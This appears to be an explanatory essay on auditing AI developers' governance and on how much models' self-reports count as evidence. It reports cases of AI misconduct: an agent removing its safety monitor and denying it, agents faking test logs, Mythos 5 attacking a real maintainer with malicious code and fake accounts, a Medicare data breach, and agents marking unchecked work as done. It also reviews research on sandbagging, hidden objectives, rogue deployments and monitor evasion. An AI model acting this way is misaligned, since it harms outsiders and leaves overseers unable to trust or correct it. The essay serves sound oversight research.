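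When evidence is incomplete, a gate can also ask a person. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) does this if the action is reversible, and blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or lacks a required source. But blocking an action can harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands excessive personal data. A monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit and has no chance to negotiate.

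No register records medical judgement either. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wants the pilot halted.

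Even if the physicians found no errors in the 1,250 requests, the 3/n rule would only put the error rate for that group below about 0.24%. An outside gate could check each later renewal for a valid prescription and new drug interactions, but the decision to keep the patient on the medicine would still rest on the system's track record.

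## The view that independent auditors must check how a system is governed

The organisation that runs a gate decides which actions count as high-risk, what evidence the gate requires and who may change its policy. The gate will reliably apply even a careless policy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to examine the company as well as its AI systems. In what they call frontier AI auditing, third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

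### What counts as evidence of governance

Suppose the company that owns the payment agent claims that the agent is well governed. A written policy shows only what the company intended. An auditor could also ask for a list of who may approve, stop or override the agent's actions, proof that the agent cannot edit its own rules or permissions, evidence that the company has practised stopping the agent, and records of release decisions.

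The map should name the people, and their deputies, who may approve a new version of the agent, raise the £1,000 payment limit, or stop or restart the agent. The auditor compares the map with the permissions that the company's computers actually grant. If the map lists only the finance director as able to raise the limit, but eleven engineers have accounts that can edit the permission checker, the map is wrong. Interviews also help, because staff may know that everyone asks a particular engineer instead of the director.

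To check that the agent cannot change its own rules, the auditor lists every place where the company stores a rule or permission and finds out which accounts can write to each one. Testers then use the agent's credentials to try to change a rule. They should also try indirect routes, such as editing the script that installs the checker or asking a second agent with wider permissions to make the change. A failed attempt rules out only the route that the testers tried, so the list of accounts has to come from the systems that grant access.

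In a rehearsed stop, the person named on the map stops the agent while it is working, preferably without advance notice. The auditor measures the time from the alarm to the agent's last action and checks that copies and scheduled tasks have stopped as well. If the agent pays a supplier every two minutes and the director takes 40 minutes to cut off its access, 20 more payments could go out. The £5,000 daily limit would then protect the company more than the stop would. A successful drill on a weekday morning is only weak evidence that the stop would work as well on a Sunday night.

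A record of a release decision should contain the standard that the company set before testing, the test results, the name of the person who decided and any objections from staff. The company should also keep records of the releases it refused. If it has approved all of the last 20 proposed releases, an auditor cannot tell from the approvals alone whether all 20 were good enough or whether nobody there ever refuses one.

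### A shelved model and a late warning

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

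A company gives up a lot when it drops a planned release, so doing so is better evidence of a working release process than a policy document. But Jain's explanation is still a company's description of itself. An auditor would want to see the standard as it stood before the tests, then look at the next decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor should be able to establish from its records whether that model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, or whether someone changed the standard in between.

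The other case concerns what happens after something goes wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

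An auditor would establish when anyone at OpenAI first detected the breach, when a person with authority to notify outsiders learned of it, and when that person decided to notify them. If detection took most of the time, the company's monitoring failed, but if staff knew in June, the failure lay in how the company reports and acts on bad news. The two dates alone don't show which failure occurred, and the two failures need different remedies. A map of authority also needs to show who must inform the people affected, including those outside the company.

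### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication has limits because developers have good reasons to keep some safety-relevant details confidential, and outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. Financial auditors already handle these problems by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that others can use.

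At the end of 2025, AI had little independent auditing of this kind. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly assessed what models could do and paid less attention to how companies made decisions. They usually evaluated a system at a single point in time, even though developers kept updating it.

An audit of a single system can be accurate and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

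- The auditor examines the public product, but the company also runs an internal model with wider permissions.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company later adds a tool or loosens a filter.
- Each component is safe alone, but the assembled system is not.
- The public interface is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are exposed.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware evidence matters partly because it can reveal activity that a company has not mentioned. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If reliable records account for 70 million, any hidden training run on those chips used at most 2 million. Few other methods can put an upper limit on activity that nobody observed. Accounting for chip use is technically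 difficult, though, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to take claims about computing on trust.

Some of the paper's authors have a stake in its conclusions. Three work for the AI Underwriting Company or UL Solutions, which sell assurance services, and three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The paper counts one of METR's reviews among the first audits at the lowest level it defines. It also says that its listed authors may not agree with every claim.

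### AI Assurance Levels

An audit's conclusion means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost figures are very uncertain estimates. The last row of the table is an inference from METR's published reviews.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
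| Access | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Partial access to the internals of key systems; computing and decision records; staff interviews | All weights and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several teams |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
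| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
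| Readiness in January 2026 | Achievable, with pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
| Position in December 2026 | In use | Approached on single topics | No example among METR's reviews | No example among METR's reviews |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two forecasts for the higher levels assumed significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues link AAL-4 to arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. They suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need AAL-4.

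AAL-2 audits are limited partly because they rely on sampling. Suppose a company made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped its own safety review in 40 of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has only about a 1% chance of missing every violation. If the company skipped the review just four times, the chance of missing all four is about 65%, and even a sample of 100 would miss them about 6% of the time. An AAL-2 audit can therefore catch frequent violations but may easily miss a rare one, which could involve the most important release. If the company chooses which records to hand over, the audit can be much more likely to miss violations.

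Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes materially. Governance changes slowly enough to review once or twice a year. Releases and incidents should trigger their own reviews, and fast-changing settings need automated monitoring.

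### What outside reviewers have seen and disputed

Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. For its 2025 review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and written answers to questions. It also interviewed key employees.

The reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while disputing the evidence for them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk of such sabotage causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disputed how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so similar behaviour could have gone unnoticed. METR also said it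 would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The next review, METR (2026), was harsher. It found inadequate evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it fully. The claim was probably true, but the report had not verified it. METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

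Access to private material revealed a different problem in the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the estimate was or how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

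The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had much deeper access by then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their best guess was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

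This work resembles AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records, but it concentrated on one question, so it supports no general conclusion about how Anthropic governs its agents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

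METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR also received private information on how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It examined whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. An audit limited to public products would have missed this risk.

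### What laws and agreements require

Few rules yet require an outside audit. Developers can comply with California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, without hiring an auditor. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance and their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks and protects whistleblowers.

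New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives companies 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

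Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally gave no dates, but in December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external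 auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

| Instrument | Outside check | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers describe their use of third parties; no compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory annual audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
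| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Law takes effect in 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Applies to companies that sign |
| White House accord | Signatories hire an external auditor | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |

The incident rules might not have produced an earlier warning about Medicare. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways. A data breach with minor direct effects would probably fall outside it, and any report would go to California's emergency services office. Australia would need to create its own notification duty or require notification by contract.

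### Who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it

Critics most often object that an auditor who depends on a company will go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues agree that making the fee independent of the verdict is not enough, since the auditor may still hope for more work. In other fields, it is a common warning sign when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but that threshold would be hard to apply in an industry with so few leading developers. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and they called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

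Anthropic did not pay METR for its autumn assessment, although it supplied free use of its models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to give it access. Companies in METR's four-developer pilot could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information. METR is unusually open about this dependence, and says its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

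In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor in a similar position would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

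Working inside the company could strengthen those ties. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors among employees a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares the worry. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict. Rotating the auditors who work on site would be one compromise, though it would mean losing what they had learned.

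Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Using several evaluators makes the company less dependent on one organisation's judgement, but a company that chooses all of them can still favour the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors.

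A stronger remedy is for someone other than the company to order the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. A legal duty to be audited, such as the one in Illinois, makes it harder for a company to stop the audits after a bad result, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent.

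### Checklists and scarce expertise

An independent auditor can still do a poor job. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", in which a company has every required document and the auditor never checks whether anyone follows them. To prevent this, they want auditors to choose their own measures and change the audit's scope when they find something unexpected. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

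The White House accord does little to prevent superficial audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from accreditation requirements, but the gap in the accord is real.

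Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, which was enough to address one difficult question but far too little to examine every part of a large developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for areas such as biology or computer security.

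Many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. This is looser than the rule in financial auditing, and it makes it more important that the lead auditor can challenge the specialists.

### Secrecy and claims too vague to check

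Auditors who see confidential material usually cannot publish all of it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. METR's longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could accelerate other AI developers.

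This reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But readers who see only METR's conclusion have little means of checking it. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders cannot reproduce the check. By that standard, the public version is fragile even if the private one is sound.

Some measures partly address the problem of redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given, their materiality, and the balance between the company's interests and the public's. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives a count of five redacted passages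 in that report. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Edwards remains sceptical and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic question of whether there is anything to audit yet. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, wants outside investigators to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as possible. Scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and could more easily spot an evaluator that was too friendly to a company.

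This is a good argument against auditing a claim such as "the risk of losing control is low", but a weaker one against auditing claims about governance. "No account available to the agent can change the payment limit" and "the finance director can stop every copy within ten minutes" are already precise enough to check. Auditors could start with claims like these while researchers work out how to measure the larger risk.

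Governance evidence also avoids a difficulty with testing models, whose behaviour can depend on who is asking. The list of accounts that can edit the payment checker, for example, is the same whoever requests it. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. An embedded auditor who works through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

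## How far a system's or developer's account of itself counts as evidence

An auditor can use sources other than the agent to find out who may edit the payment checker. Asking the agent would be easier, though, and buyers often have little besides its statements and its developer's documents. These self-descriptions fall into four kinds, and each is informative under different conditions.

| Self-description | Example | What would make it informative |
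|---|---|---|
| A model's statement about its values | "I would never deceive a supplier" | Models that do deceive suppliers say this less often |
| A model's prediction of its behaviour | "I would refuse 95 of these 100 forged invoices" | Testers run the 100 invoices and count |
| A model's report of what it has done | "I checked the total before paying" | A record that the model did not write confirms it |
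| A developer's published document | "Our tests found no serious problems" | Outsiders can repeat the tests, or a false statement costs the developer something |

Statements about values are the hardest to use as evidence because no single event proves them true. An auditor can only check how often models that behave differently make the same statement.

### When a report changes nothing

Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent then says that it is safe. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

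new odds = old odds × (chance that a safe agent says this ÷ chance that an unsafe agent says this).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe agents both make the statement 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If unsafe agents make it only 19% of the time, the ratio is 5, the odds rise to 20 to 1, and the buyer should be about 95% confident that the agent is safe.

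Training can make a model's account of itself weaker evidence. If a developer teaches all its models to describe themselves as honest, the dishonest ones will also claim to be honest. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives a harmless example. A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without examining itself. Lindsey calls such a report ungrounded. A grounded report would change if the state it describes were different, so it can provide evidence about that state.

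The best evidence for self-reports therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answer and can change it.

### Reports about internal states

Lindsey tested grounding by inserting known concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial succeeded only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and also named the concept. Otherwise, the model might have inferred the injection from its own output.

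Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, none of the production models reported one. Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the model did not say "yes" more often, so the injections did not simply make it more likely to agree. Some variants trained to avoid refusals reported injections that had not happened, which suggests the low false-alarm rate depends on how developers train the model.

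In this test, a report of an injection is much stronger evidence than a failure to report one. Opus 4.1 made no false reports in 100 trials, which by the 3/n rule puts its false-alarm rate below about 3%. It is therefore at least six or seven times as likely to report an injection correctly when there is one as to report one when there is none. A failure to report an injection has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.8, because the model misses most injections.

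Lindsey warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that the injections put models in an unnatural situation. Models also added details they may have made up, such as how the thought felt.

A stricter design rules out clues in the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes injecting a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removing the injection before the second. The transcript is the same with or without the injection, so any above-chance accuracy must depend on the model's hidden states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where it says the injection occurred. A model may therefore process information about its own state without reporting it, which is another reason to give little weight to the absence of a report.

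### Behaviour learned in training

Auditors want to know what habits a model learned in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a model describe those habits. They first trained hundreds of copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as introducing errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own habit, and attached it to models with habits that were not in the adapter's training data.

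The adapter correctly described the behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models, which their makers had trained not to confess. That measure is generous, since a real auditor would not know which answer was correct. An AI auditor identified the behaviour in 59% of runs using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool tested.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the two sandbagging models from the auditing game that the human auditors had struggled with. With it, these models described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but similar models that were not sandbagging did so in 15.8%. The likelihood ratio is about 2. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, one response describing sandbagging raises that to about 19%, and one that doesn't lowers it to about 8%. Asking again helps less than it seems to, because a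 model that gives one false report may repeat it.

An adapter can also get a model to report many of its habits but not the aim behind them. One test model had learned dozens of ways to exploit biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. With the adapter, the test model reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, up from two without the adapter. It never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model.

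In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that adapters like Shenoy and colleagues' missed some planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter, which also uses the model's training data, detected all seven behaviours in their tests and roughly halved the rate of false reports. An outside auditor would need the developer to hand over that data.

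In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, Qwen models without an adapter described their own habits correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With an adapter, the largest model reached 77.3% on held-out habits of the kinds used in training. The adapter results are therefore weak evidence of what a model will volunteer. An adapter's output is also closer to evidence from a model's internals than to self-description, since an auditor with access to the weights can train the adapter and choose the questions.

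### Training models to confess

A model that can describe a hidden objective may still deny having one. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit ordinary mistakes, then tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective. For each of 385 school-level questions, the training examples showed a right answer and a wrong answer, each followed by an honest reply when the user asked whether the answer was true.

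The researchers then gave the model long tasks with instructions to pursue a particular objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and to keep that objective secret. Afterwards, they questioned the model.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. With it, the model's average F1 score was 0.98. F1 combines the share of secret objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. The model falsely admitted an objective in at most 1% of cases. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story reduced the share of details recovered on one of the four tasks.

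These figures imply that the model admitted about 96% of its secret objectives. If an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that the model has a secret objective, an admission raises that to about 91% and a denial lowers it to about 0.4%, so even a denial is informative here, unlike in Lindsey's experiment.

However, the setting was favourable because the objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat them. Li and colleagues caution that a model might acquire an objective in training and be unable to put it into words. The confessions also described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An auditor could therefore use them to learn about a model's instructions but would need other evidence of its actions.

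The training did not improve the model's conduct either. The model completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. It also became worse at following its operator's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, with compliance falling from 72% to 61%. The model may therefore have confessed more partly because it was less likely to obey the order to keep quiet, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

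Training a model to confess lost most of its benefit when the model learned to admit mistakes that researchers had written for it, rather than mistakes it had learned to make itself. The benefit also largely disappeared when the "honest" replies in training matched the facts but contradicted what the model believed. Asking about hidden objectives worked better than asking about harm, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

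### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model's explanation of an answer can be sensible and still omit what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by arranging the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. This pushed models towards answering A on the next question, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Shenoy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that self-reports are often unreliable. Lindsey notes that models can also misdescribe the internal methods they use for calculations.

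Checking each step of an explanation will not reveal a cause that the explanation leaves out. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions by changing the suspected cause and seeing the answer change. An auditor can use the same method on an agent, for example by changing the supplier's name on an invoice and checking whether the agent still approves it for the reasons it gave.

### An attack that the model called harmful

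In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was running. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

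In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation to compare what the model said with what it did. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the test's scope.

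With about four additions, the model was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs. The prohibition greatly reduced attacks, but the model's own judgement that the attack was harmful had no detectable effect in the experiment.

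Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, said the same and did not attack. The models that attacked said this as readily as the one that didn't, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 in this setting as evidence of whether a model would attack. Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

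The size of the gap between the models' words and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. An auditor who reports a model's answers should therefore also report the exact questions.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. It mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although people use such assistants too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

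A monitor that accepted those reasons could mistake a real attack for part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, a model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of how it behaves on such tasks.

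### Reports of finished work

An agent's report of what it has done is easier to check than its values, but users may not check it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case OpenAI disclosed in October. An agent moving a program to a new version removed the program's connection to a safety monitor, then told the user it had not. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Other agents have faked test logs or wrongly told a user a deletion could not be rolled back.

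The denial may have been a lie or a mistake, but in either case the user can check it by comparing the old program with the new one. The denial alone could not show whether the monitor was still in place, because an agent that had left it there would have given the same answer.

Unchecked claims are probably much more common than proven lies. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent changed code and finished without checking the result. They studied 45 real work sessions from April to October 2026, all from one developer's computer. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code.

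A set of rules was used to search each episode for any check after the last edit, such as running the changed program, opening the web page or running a test. No check was found in 224 episodes (25.1%). The first author then examined a sample of 30 episodes labelled unverified and another 30 labelled verified. He agreed with 25 of the unverified labels and 29 of the verified ones. After correcting for these errors, the estimated share of episodes without a check is 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

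The agent also kept a to-do list. Of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the "completed" label. A manager who read only the list would have seen all 322 as finished.

Many of the edits labelled "unverified" may have worked, and the developer may have tested some of them by hand, which the logs would not show. Conversely, the rules count an edit as verified if a check ran, even if the check failed. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules missed several kinds of check and put the rate at 42.1%.

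Khan and Kumar K S present their study as a pilot. It covers one developer using one product, the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor, so it cannot establish a rate for coding agents in general. They also cite *AgentLens*, which found missing checks, blind retries or repeated breakages in 10.7% of successful benchmark runs by a different agent. The two figures measure different things, but both studies found agents finishing work without adequate checks.

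### What developers publish

Developers describe their models' abilities, test results and known risks in documents called system cards. An outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a released model and compare the result with the card, but cannot repeat a private red-team exercise or test a model that the company uses only internally.

More than half of the safety entries in the *AI Agent Index* list no public information, so for many agents there is little to check. Even a published statement can have weak support, as METR found with the staff survey behind one of Anthropic's risk claims.

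Companies have started to publish more about their failures. In September 2026, OpenAI released a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. A report of a failure is fairly strong evidence that the failure happened, because a company has little reason to invent one. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence that no failure happened, since outsiders cannot tell whether the company had no incident, missed one or chose not to report it.

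A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

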